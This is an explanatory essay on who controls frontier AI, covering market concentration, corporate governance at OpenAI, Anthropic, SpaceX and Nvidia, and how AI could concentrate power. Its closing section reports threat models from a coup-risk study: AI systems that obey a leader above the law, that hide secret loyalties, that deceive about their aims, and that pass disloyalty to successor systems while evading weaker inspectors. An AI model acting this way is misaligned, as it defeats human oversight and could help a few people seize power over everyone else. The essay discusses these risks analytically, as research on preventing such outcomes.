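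Nvidia designs its chips but relies on other companies, mainly Taiwan's TSMC, to make them. TSMC's 72.5 percent share is of contract manufacturing for all kinds of chips, including those in phones. Akimitsu reports that 92 percent of the most advanced processors come from Taiwan. Someone who designed a better chip than Nvidia's would probably still have to wait for manufacturing capacity at TSMC. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) cites supply-chain sources who thought TSMC had become more open about using its bargaining power over customers.

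The memory market has become less concentrated. SK hynix had 64 percent of the market in the second quarter of 2025, but Samsung more than doubled its share over the following year. The concentration index fell by about 850 points, although three firms still supply the whole market.

A monopoly over an input can matter even when the input is a tiny part of a product's cost. If an ingredient makes up 0.1 percent of a chip's cost, doubling its price raises the cost of the chip by only 0.1 percent, but nobody can make the chip without it. Akimitsu gives the example of gallium. China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary supply of the metal, and in 2024 it banned exports to the United States. A government holds this power, so a list of AI companies and their bosses would not include it.

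### Data centres, models and apps

The cloud market looks competitive. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held 61 percent of it in the third quarter of 2026, down from the 63 percent reported a year earlier in Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). Two AI companies, Anthropic and Musk's SpaceX, entered Synergy's top ten for the first time.

However, TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) reports that AI services make up only about a third of that market. The rest includes ordinary storage and business software. Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

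Models have the lowest concentration index in the table, and Akimitsu argues that public debate has therefore focused on the wrong layer. The figure for models comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models. Akimitsu acknowledges that one platform doesn't cover the whole market. OpenRouter's data leaves out everyone who uses ChatGPT directly, and people who sign up for a service that makes switching easy are probably unusually willing to switch, so the true index could well be higher.

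The index also depends on which models count as substitutes. OpenRouter's customers use everything from cheap models for simple chores to the most capable ones. If only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could do a certain job, and they split the work evenly, the index for that job would be 3,333. A company that wants an AI system to sort its email has far more choice than one that wants it to do original research. The market for the most capable models matters more to the question of who controls transformative AI, because those models are the most likely to change society.

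The model market also looks different by country than by company. Chinese developers accounted for about 66 percent of OpenRouter use in July 2026 and American developers for 33 percent. The index for countries, based on the number of frontier models released, rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in the first seven months of 2026. The sample is broad, with 164 models in 2025 alone, and obscure models count as much as famous ones. Still, it suggests that nearly all competition takes place within or between China and the United States.

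Concentration is harder to measure among applications because many people use several. Google's Gemini app has reached 1 billion users, according to IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* (2026), while ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users. The two figures may count users differently, and the same person can appear in both, so they can't be used to calculate market shares. Still, Google has built a huge audience despite ChatGPT's head start.

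### Why size pays

Training a model costs the same no matter how many people use it. This fixed cost favours large companies because they can spread it over more sales. Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI, mostly for research and training rather than for serving customers. Its revenue that year was only $4.5 billion. With ten times the revenue, it would have spent a tenth as much per dollar of sales on the same research.

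Serving customers also costs money, since every answer takes computing time. Size is therefore less of an advantage in AI than in ordinary software, which costs almost nothing to copy, and a small company with an efficient model has more room to compete.

AI companies also benefit from economies of scope, meaning savings from making several products together. The same model can write contracts, debug programs and answer customer complaints. A company that has trained it for one of these jobs can expand into the others cheaply, while a specialist has to pay for its own model or rent one from a potential rival.

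Users also help pay for the next model. Anthropic's annualised revenue (a recent period's sales scaled up to a year) rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and its spending on compute reportedly doubled in the next quarter to about $6 billion. Epoch AI works through what could happen if such growth continued. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20 percent of the world's AI compute, and theirs quadrupled each year while the world's tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80 percent within five.

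Epoch calls this a naive illustration, and it probably is. Worldwide capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch sees no guarantee that rapid growth will continue after 2026. Even the richest companies are struggling to fund it. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that infrastructure spending by the five largest owners of data centres is growing at about 70 percent a year, while their operating cash flow is growing at only about 23 percent. Alphabet has already raised $85 billion by selling shares. The need to raise such sums could slow the leading companies, but it also keeps almost everyone else out of the industry.

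More users can also give a company better data. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) models this "data flywheel", in which people use a model, their feedback improves it, and the improvement attracts more people. The outcome depends on how strongly use improves the model relative to how quickly the data lose their value. Several firms can coexist until this ratio passes a threshold, after which the market tips towards one. The paper argues that the industry is moving past that threshold as companies rely more on human feedback and machine-generated data, and less on public text that anyone can copy. This is a theoretical result, and the ratio is hard to measure in the real industry.

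The last advantage may become the most important. If a model can do some of the research needed to build its successor, its maker can improve its models faster than a rival with a worse model. The effect is small as long as the rival can buy access to the same model, but it would be much larger if the leader kept its best model for its own researchers.

### What the index misses

The index treats every firm as a separate competitor, but AI companies often aren't. Suppose Google owned 10 percent of Anthropic. If a customer who brought in $100 of profit left Gemini for Claude, Google would lose $100 but gain $10 through its stake (assuming Anthropic made the same profit). If Anthropic also rented Google's data centres to serve that customer, Google would get back more. Google would have less reason to compete for the customer, but the index would be the same as if the companies had no connection.

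Microsoft is similarly one of OpenAI's investors and suppliers, and it sells OpenAI's models to its own cloud customers. OpenAI used to receive 20 percent of the revenue from those sales, but according to Epoch AI it has received none since the companies renegotiated in April 2026. OpenAI has also signed cloud deals with Google and Amazon, so it now depends less on Microsoft and more on companies that compete with it or back a rival.

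Anthropic is also tied to companies it competes with. In 2025 it paid its cloud partners about $360 million, or 8 percent of its revenue, as their share of the Claude sales they handled. In 2026 it agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of one xAI data centre, Colossus 1, and part of another. Musk therefore makes money from the growth of a company whose models compete with xAI's Grok.

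Shared suppliers create another kind of dependence. Cloud companies own nearly all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. If one of these cloud companies failed, raised its prices or favored some customers over others, several supposedly independent AI companies could suffer at once.

Part of what Nvidia invests in AI companies can come back to it as sales. It bought shares in Anthropic, which rents computing power from cloud companies, which buy chips from Nvidia. Nvidia's annual report also mentions an "AI research and deployment company" that brought in meaningful revenue indirectly, by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch thinks this was very likely OpenAI. A chipmaker that also chooses which AI companies to fund has some influence over who gets to compete, although there is nothing inherently wrong with a supplier financing its customers.

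These investments have also kept competitors in business. In 2025, Anthropic spent more on compute than it earned in revenue, so it couldn't have grown as it did without outside money. Forbidding the cloud companies to invest might have reduced cross-holdings, but it might also have left the industry with one fewer frontier company.

### Buying up and down the chain

A merger between companies at different layers doesn't change the index. Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka rüzgarı sürüyor* (2026) reports that Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The two don't compete for the same customers, so the deal doesn't change any market shares. Nvidia says it wants to make AI more open and accessible. But it will also own a site where many developers find models, and could steer them towards models that run best on its chips.

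SpaceX bought xAI earlier in 2026 and later bought the maker of Cursor, a tool that helps programmers write code with AI. Cursor had offered its customers models from several companies, including OpenAI. In August OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the cut-off date. OpenAI had a clear business reason not to supply a company that now belonged to Musk. But the episode shows how a purchase in one layer of the industry can reduce customers' choice in another, even though the number of model makers stays the same.

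Economists call it foreclosure when a company uses its control of an input to shut out rivals who need it. Long-term contracts can have a similar effect without a merger. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in two quarters, and multiyear memory contracts accounted for most of the latest increase. These contracts protect Nvidia from shortages, but they could also leave less memory for other chip designers.

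Integration can help customers too. If a chipmaker, a cloud company and a model developer each have a monopoly and each add a markup, the final price is higher than if one company owned all three. So a vertical merger may lower prices while giving one company control over more decisions. People who worry mainly about prices might therefore disagree about the merger with people who worry about power.

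### Signs of competition

The companies with the most chips haven't always had the best models. At the end of 2025 Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute and Meta about a tenth, more than OpenAI rented. Yet in May 2026 Epoch AI judged Google behind OpenAI and Anthropic at getting AI to carry out programming tasks, and Meta was still trying to catch up. Both companies use many of their chips for purposes other than frontier AI, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see.

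The order among the leaders isn't fixed either. Anthropic had perhaps half as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2024 and about 70 percent as much a year later. Epoch now expects it to be one of the two companies that gain the most ground. A market where a newer company can nearly catch the pioneer in a few years is far from a settled monopoly. But when Anthropic overtakes Google, one large company replaces another, and smaller companies may get no closer to the top.

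Open-weight models put more pressure on the leading AI companies, because many companies can compete to offer the same model at the lowest price. Epoch considers open-weight models such as DeepSeek's "not too far behind in quality". This competition limits what OpenAI can charge for tasks that DeepSeek's models can also do.

How much the lag matters depends on the use. A law firm that wants documents summarized will hardly notice if its model is several months behind. But if AI research speeds up, the same lag could matter a great deal, because the leader might improve more in those months than in the previous few years. The availability of open-weight models is therefore stronger evidence against high prices than against one company pulling far ahead.

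Renting an H100 chip cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 by the end of 2024, but rental prices rose by about 30 percent in 2026. Epoch thinks purchases by OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause. The price of new chips relative to their performance still falls by around 30 percent a year. Small developers benefit from better chips, but to rent them they have to bid against the two companies whose demand is probably raising prices.

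### Will one company win?

Economists disagree about whether the market for AI models will end in monopoly. In *Concentrating intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2025) describe fierce competition among the leading companies, but say that economies of scale and scope "may create a tendency towards greater market concentration". Their 2024 draft, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, was more definite, saying that the market for the most capable models "will have a tendency towards concentration".

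Two of their concerns go beyond the cost of training. One is tipping, where a small lead attracts so many customers or so much data that it becomes permanent. The other is vertical integration, where a company uses its power in one layer to gain power in the next. They also discuss natural monopoly, where one firm can serve the market more cheaply than several could. Breaking up that firm would raise costs, and the pieces might merge or fail until one was left. A monopoly won by shutting out competitors is a different problem, though both markets would have a concentration index near 10,000.

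*AI and the Economy* (2026) argues that AI both lowers barriers for new companies and strengthens dominant ones. The two effects may occur in different parts of the industry. AI makes it cheaper to start a company that sells software to dentists, but it does much less to lower the cost of building a chip factory.

In Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026), the economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato goes further, claiming that a small number of companies "control all the infrastructure" needed for advanced AI. This is nearly true of the most advanced chips but not of compute as a whole, because Epoch estimates that the five best-supplied developers used less than half of it at the end of 2025. Fortunato's larger worry is that control of essential technology lets companies set rules that governments used to set. That doesn't require a monopoly, since three companies with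 similar interests might do it as easily as one.

Competition authorities have so far focused on particular risks. As Akimitsu recounts, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority reviewed the model market in 2023 and treated computing power mainly as a barrier to new entrants. The US Federal Trade Commission's 2025 study examined whether partnerships between cloud companies and model developers affect access to inputs such as computing power. Akimitsu thinks both approaches neglect the industry's most concentrated layers, many of which antitrust law can't easily reach because they are abroad or under state control.

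Compute shares may be the best early sign of whether a few companies are coming to dominate frontier AI. OpenAI and Anthropic together had only 15 to 20 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If they reach 40 percent by 2028, as in Epoch's illustration, newcomers will have much less compute left to rent, no matter how many models OpenRouter offers.

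## Who can overrule the heads of the AI companies?

At each frontier AI company, the chief executive usually decides what to build and when to release it. The surest way to overrule a chief executive who won't listen is to dismiss them. In an ordinary listed company, shareholders elect the directors, who hire and dismiss the chief executive. Of the companies below, only Nvidia follows this pattern without giving anyone special voting rights.

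| Company | Chief executive | Who can dismiss him | Who chooses those people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | The board | Zuckerberg, with about 60% of the votes |
| Alphabet (Google) | Sundar Pichai | The board | Co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, if they vote together |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Elon Musk | Holders of ten-vote shares | Musk holds most of these shares himself |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | The company's board | The OpenAI Foundation, whose directors choose their own successors |
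| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | The board | A trust elects four of seven directors, and the co-founders control the election of the rest |
| Nvidia | Jensen Huang | The board | Shareholders, with one vote a share |

Demis Hassabis is missing from the table because Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet. Pichai is his boss and could replace him without asking any shareholder.

### Ten votes a share

A company with dual-class shares sells the public one kind of share and lets insiders, usually the founders, keep another kind with more votes. Both kinds normally have the same claim on profits. Insiders typically get 10 votes a share, and sometimes 20, according to Fortune (2026).

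Suppose a founder owns a fraction s of a company's N shares. Each of his shares has ten votes, and everyone else's have one. He then has 10sN votes and the others have (1 − s)N, so his fraction of all the votes is:

10sN ÷ [10sN + (1 − s)N] = 10s ÷ (9s + 1)

If a founder's shares carry 10 votes each and all other shares carry one, he has 60 percent of the votes with 13 percent of the shares. This is roughly Zuckerberg's position at Meta. Such a founder has a majority when he owns more than one-eleventh of the company, or about 9.1 percent. With 20 votes a share, the threshold would fall to one twenty-first, or about 4.8 percent.

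Founders can therefore sell a lot of shares without losing control. A founder who sells half of a 20 percent stake still has 53 percent of the votes, down from 71 percent (assuming the shares he sells become ordinary one-vote shares, as they usually do). Issuing new shares to outsiders doesn't dilute his votes quickly either. If a founder owns 13 percent of a company, it would have to issue 43 percent more shares before he lost his majority of the votes.

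If every other shareholder at Meta voted against Zuckerberg, he would still win by about 60 to 40. A proposal he opposes can therefore lose heavily at the annual meeting even when most of the other shareholders' votes are in favor. If it gets 30 percent of the total vote, it has the support of about three-quarters of the votes he doesn't control.

Alphabet works similarly, except that it also has shares with no votes. Page and Brin together have held just over half of the votes in recent years, though neither has a majority alone. If they agreed, they could replace the directors who employ Pichai.

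These arrangements are spreading. In 2025, 41 percent of companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10 percent over the previous four and a half decades, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter cited by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

### Only Musk can dismiss Musk

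SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, so SpaceX's rules now determine who controls xAI. When SpaceX went public in June, it gave ten votes to each Class B share, which insiders hold, and one vote to each Class A share, which the public can buy. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Class B holders also elect a majority of the directors on their own. Musk had about 85 percent of the votes before the listing.

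These arrangements are a strong form of ordinary founder control, but SpaceX also has a more unusual provision. *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows* (Wang and Binnie, 2026) reports, from an excerpt of the filing, that only a vote of the Class B holders can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman, so the board cannot dismiss him. The Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk told Wang and Binnie that a board can normally dismiss the chief executive, and that a controlling shareholder has to respond by replacing the board. Meta's directors, for example, could in principle dismiss Zuckerberg, who would then need to vote them out.

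Musk also has about 13 billion votes from shares that he may never earn. In January SpaceX's board gave him a billion restricted Class B shares. To keep them all, he has to raise the company's market value to $7.5 trillion and establish a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars. The other 302 million shares depend partly on building enormous data centres away from Earth.

The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, objects to such structures. In its letter to SpaceX, CII (2026), it says that the principle of one share, one vote keeps a board accountable to all shareholders.

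Courts can overrule a controlling founder, but their rulings may not last. A Delaware court voided Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla, where he has no shares with extra votes. He then moved Tesla's legal home to Texas, where SpaceX is also incorporated. Delaware's Supreme Court reinstated the package in late 2025.

### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI is the only leading AI company whose board has dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, against his will. In 2023 a non-profit controlled the business, and its directors had no duty to increase profits for investors. According to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, Altman had helped design this arrangement so that OpenAI could build powerful AI without commercial pressure distorting its decisions. Investors had no vote on who ran the company.

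The board had six members: Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman. In a public statement, they said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work, but they gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned that day.

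By Monday the board had lost control of events. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier, also signed. Many employees held equity in the company, which was worth more than $80 billion, and its collapse would have made that equity worthless. Venture capitalists also campaigned for Altman's return.

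Altman returned as chief executive five days after his dismissal. Toner and McCauley resigned from the board, and Sutskever lost his seat. (Time attributes the dismissal to only three directors, presumably leaving out Sutskever because he changed sides.) D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary.

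Altman returned without a seat on the board and accepted an outside investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the firm had found a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board, rather than a dispute over product safety or finances, and had judged that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman then rejoined the board.

Sutskever gave a fuller account under oath, in an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026. He had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors, accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. Much of the memo's evidence was screenshots from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Sutskever had considered trying to remove Altman for at least a year, but had waited until most of the directors were not obviously friendly with Altman.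 He also thought the board had rushed the process because it was inexperienced.

Sutskever also testified that during those five days the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would take over OpenAI. He opposed it, and it did not happen. The board was trying to check its chief executive, but the merger would have put two of the leading AI companies under a single chief executive.

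### Why the directors lost

The directors had no way to keep OpenAI going without Altman. The company's value lay mostly in its researchers and engineers, who could leave, and in computing power that Microsoft supplied. Once Microsoft had offered the staff jobs, the directors risked being left with expensive contracts and few employees. Microsoft probably influenced the outcome more than any director did, although it had no vote on the board.

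Formal control of an AI company may give little power over a chief executive whom its staff and main supplier support. The New York Times concluded more broadly that "AI belongs to the capitalists now," as quoted in Time.

Another possible explanation is that the board did its job badly. It accused Altman of dishonesty without giving the staff an example, and it had no lasting successor ready. Employees who had read only one vague paragraph had little reason to risk their savings for the directors. The board might have won with the same legal powers if it had published its evidence and had a respected replacement ready. Sutskever's testimony about inexperience supports this view, though he had an interest in explaining why a plan he had helped make went wrong.

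Altman's failed dismissal shows that his power depended on other people's choices, though one case can't show which explanation is right. The employees who forced the board to take him back could probably have forced him out as well. They were a check on both him and the directors, but nobody had given them that role, and they had a financial interest in the outcome.

### OpenAI's new structure

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26 percent of the new company. Microsoft received about 27 percent, and employees and other investors received the remaining 47 percent. New investment can shrink those percentages.

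The Foundation appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time, regardless of the size of its stake. In principle, it could install a board that would dismiss Altman even if every other shareholder objected. OpenAI also committed to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, that the company's directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. Under the same commitments, a safety committee of the Foundation can stop the release of a model.

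On paper this is a strong check, stronger than any that Meta's or SpaceX's outside shareholders have. But when OpenAI completed the restructuring, nearly all the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. Directors who had approved a decision at the company were unlikely to overrule it as Foundation directors. OpenAI promised Delaware that, within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors would not serve on the company's board.

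Another difficulty is that the Foundation could destroy much of its own endowment if it provoked another walkout, whereas the old non-profit's directors could regard the money at risk as someone else's. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring, and it plans to spend that wealth on charitable work.

### Anthropic's founders and trustees

Anthropic's seven co-founders, all former OpenAI employees, designed a different arrangement for their own company. It divides control between them and a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and leaves public shareholders with almost none.

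Anthropic's co-founders own a company, Founder LLC, that holds a single Class F share carrying 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters that shareholders decide. Unlike founders who hold shares with ten votes each, they can't lose their majority by selling their stock or letting Anthropic issue more. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, and Lichtenberg notes that they could give away 98 percent and still keep their majority.

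No single founder controls the Class F share, however. Each has one vote inside Founder LLC, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, need two of the other five founders for a majority. Dario owns about 245 million ordinary shares, barely more than any of his co-founders. If most of the founders can't agree, the Class F share is voted the same way as the public shareholders' shares, which gives public investors real influence. The Class F share has no fixed expiry date, but it disappears if Founder LLC has fewer than three founders for 90 days.

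The trust holds another single share, which elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The founders have a majority in the election of the other three. The trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic, are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. When Anthropic filed to go public in October, a fifth seat on the trust was empty.

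NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust's power is to elect and remove directors, so it can't dismiss Amodei directly. But the trust's four directors are a majority of the seven, so if a simple majority is enough, they could dismiss him even if the other three objected. The founders' three directors would need at least one of the trust's directors to vote with them.

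In 2023, the trust elected only one of Anthropic's five directors, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, and a spokesperson stressed that it could not remove the chief executive. The trust still cannot do that itself, but it can now choose most of the directors, who have that power.

Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients in November 2023 that the company could not have a crisis like OpenAI's. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had talked to Anthropic while it was designing its trust, thought it could. Hadfield seems closer to the truth now that the trust elects a majority of the board. Anthropic's directors may be slower to act than OpenAI's were in 2023, because they must consider shareholders' financial interests and OpenAI's did not have to. But Anthropic's structure doesn't stop employees from threatening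 to quit if the directors do act.

The people at the top are also close to one another. Daniela Amodei chairs the board that is supposed to supervise her brother. Because the trust controls most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some rules on independent directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put her on the committee that handles nominations and corporate governance, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*

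In 2023 Anthropic said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, which it described as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong. Under such a rule, the founders' 50.1 percent would not be enough, but nobody could form a supermajority without them. Outside investors therefore could not change the trust while the founders supported it, but it would be much less secure if the trustees turned against the founders.

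### Huang's eleven days away

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, has none of these protections. He owns about 3.6 percent of the company and has one vote a share, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia, vows to be 'a better CEO'* (2026). Even if his shares had carried ten votes each, he would have had only about 27 percent of the total vote. Yet the board gave him his job back in November 2026, after publicly refusing to do so.

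Huang resigned on 12 November after reports of extramarital affairs, including one reportedly with an executive at a large Nvidia customer. American intelligence officials reportedly suspect the executive of spying for China. China denies it, and nobody has publicly proved it. Five days later, the chairman, Harvey Jones, announced that the board had unanimously accepted the resignation and did not intend to reinstate Huang (Condon and Chan, 2026, *Nvidia rejects Jensen Huang's offer to return as CEO*). Huang had offered to return only hours earlier (Hanson, 2026, *Nvidia Shuts Door on Jensen Huang Comeback*).

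By then, more than 187,000 people had signed a petition for Huang's return, by its organisers' count, including about one in five Nvidia employees, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Board Reportedly Rules Out Jensen Huang Comeback Despite Trump Backing*. Musk signed it. Trump said he would welcome Huang back, but his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted an outsider to run the company.

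On 23 November the board reinstated Huang, again unanimously. Nvidia said the directors were now satisfied with his candour and his ability to lead. It added that they had received "input from senior levels of the United States government" and were confident that his return posed no risk to national security. Trump said he had played a key role. Nvidia's shares rose 31.5 percent that day.

It is hard to tell whether the directors changed their minds in those six days because of new information or because of pressure. New assurances from the government would be a good reason to reconsider, given what the reports alleged, but the head of the government that gave them was campaigning for Huang's return.

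Like Altman, Huang lacked enough votes to protect himself and came back because others thought the company needed him. More than nine in ten OpenAI employees threatened to quit, whereas about one in five Nvidia employees signed a petition, and Huang's most powerful supporter was the president of the United States. Nvidia's directors also kept their seats and imposed some limits. Their investigation continues, a new committee of independent directors oversees export controls, and a new compliance chief will report to a board committee. Nada Kakabadse, a professor of corporate governance, told The Korea Times that when a chief executive is too big to fire, the board's job is "to fence him in".

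### Should founders be hard to remove?

Defenders of dual-class shares argue that founders need protection from impatient investors. An investor who plans to sell next year may want higher profits now, while a founder with a secure majority can spend for a decade on something that may not work. Ritter's data offer some support. Technology companies that have gone public since 1980 with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points.

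The comparison doesn't prove that founder control caused the difference. Founders of the most promising companies can demand the most control, because investors more readily accept weak voting rights in companies they badly want to own. Share prices also don't reflect harm to non-shareholders, which is the harm people worry about most with AI.

Founder control has a defence specific to AI companies. If a company wanted to hold back a dangerous new model for six months, ordinary shareholders might replace the directors with people willing to release it. Anthropic has told investors that it may delay or abandon profitable opportunities for the sake of its mission. It calls its co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" in the filing described in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The co-founders would struggle to fill that role if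 investors could dismiss them for putting the mission ahead of profit.

But votes protect founders only from shareholders. Anthropic has committed itself to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion at an annual rate, so the payments due within 12 months roughly equal a year's revenue. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, even before its listing, and could survive a bad year. But it could not pause for long without breaking contracts or raising more money from the investors it has left with almost no voting power.

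The case against founder control is that nobody can correct a founder who is wrong. Zuckerberg's voting majority allows him to hold back a dangerous model against investors' wishes, but also to release one against everyone's advice. For years, Meta resisted shareholder activists who raised concerns about children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns. The activists might have been ignored at an ordinary company too, since most investors care more about profit, but at Meta they could not have won even by persuading every shareholder except Zuckerberg.

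Giving shareholders more votes would make founders easier to overrule, but it wouldn't necessarily make AI safer. Investors who had just paid for a data centre might be especially reluctant to leave it idle. This is the best argument for bodies such as Anthropic's trust and the OpenAI Foundation, which can in principle remove a reckless chief executive without having to please investors. These bodies shift the problem of accountability to a handful of trustees, whom the public didn't choose and who might also be wrong. Still, trustees who can replace directors but can't run the company have less opportunity to abuse their power than a founder who can do both.

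Anthropic's trust has never tried to force out a chief executive, and the OpenAI Foundation has not tried again since OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. If Anthropic's trustees did try, they would need the staff to stay and the cloud companies to keep supplying computing power. Amazon and Google rent Anthropic the computers it runs on, and each owns more than $100 billion of the company. Most of their shares carry no general votes, and Microsoft also had no vote at OpenAI in 2023.

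## How could a lead in AI become power over everyone else?

Even a chief executive nobody can fire depends on other people. Zuckerberg can outvote all of Meta's other shareholders, but he can't build its models alone. The argument that AI could let a few people rule everyone else starts from the possibility that those few would no longer need other people's help.

### Why rulers need other people

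A dictator needs soldiers to use force, officials to carry out his orders and workers to produce what his government spends. Any of them may refuse, stall, strike or leak his plans, so he has to keep enough of them on his side. Other large undertakings also depend on many people. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million, according to 80,000 Hours.

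Subordinates who refuse an order don't always stop it. In October 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than obey, and the next official in line carried out the order. But the public was outraged, and Nixon resigned within ten months. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report published by the research organisation Forethought, cites this episode as an example of how subordinates limit a leader's power.

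AI would remove this limit if it could do the subordinates' work and obeyed whoever gave it orders, and if its owner could run enough copies. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described labour as something valuable that nobody can take away from a person. People who lost their jobs to AI would keep their votes, but they would have no work to withhold. A billionaire could also turn money into labour much faster, because he would need only more chips and electricity, whereas now he has to find people with the right skills, persuade them to join him and organise them.

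Davidson and colleagues estimate how large such a workforce could be. They expect the biggest AI company to have enough chips in 2030 for about 10²³ calculations a second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used its calculations as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run:

10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 1 million copies, or up to 10²³ ÷ 10¹³ = 10 billion copies

Each copy could work all 8,760 hours in a year, almost five times as many as the average American worker. The copies would therefore do the work of between 5 million and 50 billion people. About 20 million people work in research and development worldwide, so even 5 million would equal a quarter of them.

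The range is too wide to be much use for predicting what would happen, and nobody knows when AI will match the brain's efficiency. The estimate is also based on one company having the equivalent of 100 million H100 chips, about five times what Epoch AI thinks all chip designers together had sold by the end of 2025.

A ruler whose AI did most of the work might still depend on people. If AI did 95 percent of the work of running a power grid, the engineers who did the rest could still shut the grid down by staying home, and they might have more bargaining power than before. Hadshar accepts that something like this could happen for a while. Manual work may be harder to automate, so the people who do it could gain influence and use it to strengthen democratic institutions. She worries about the period after AI can do nearly everything. She said she wouldn't be very concerned about extreme power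 concentration if AI stayed at its present level forever.

### Three risk factors for a coup

Davidson and colleagues consider AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as strategy, weapons development and hacking. They describe what would make it easier for leaders to seize power, but make no claim about how many would want to.

The report's first concern is AI workforces that are loyal to one leader. A head of government or a chief executive might replace staff with AI systems that put the leader's orders above the law. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of the report's scenarios, a government under threat from a rival hurriedly buys military robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state. Nobody settles which takes priority, so the robots will follow some illegal orders.

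The authors expect strong public pressure to make such systems obey the law. But a leader benefits from loyal staff right away, even if he never thinks of a coup, and it is hard to specify how AI should behave when a president and a court disagree about what is legal. (Leaders do sometimes limit themselves. George Washington declined to seek a third term, and most of his successors followed his example.)

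AI systems could also have secret loyalties. Like a human spy, such a system would seem to serve the institution that used it while working for someone else. Developers can already train AI to deceive people about its aims, but the deception is basic and easy to discover. The training also takes a lot of technical work, which a conspirator would struggle to hide from colleagues. Hiding it would be easier if AI systems did most of the development work, because fewer people would be watching. One generation of disloyal systems might then help make the next disloyal, and this could continue until a government was using them.

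Detection methods will improve too, but outside inspectors would be at a disadvantage if their own AI were weaker than the system they were inspecting or if the company withheld its training data.

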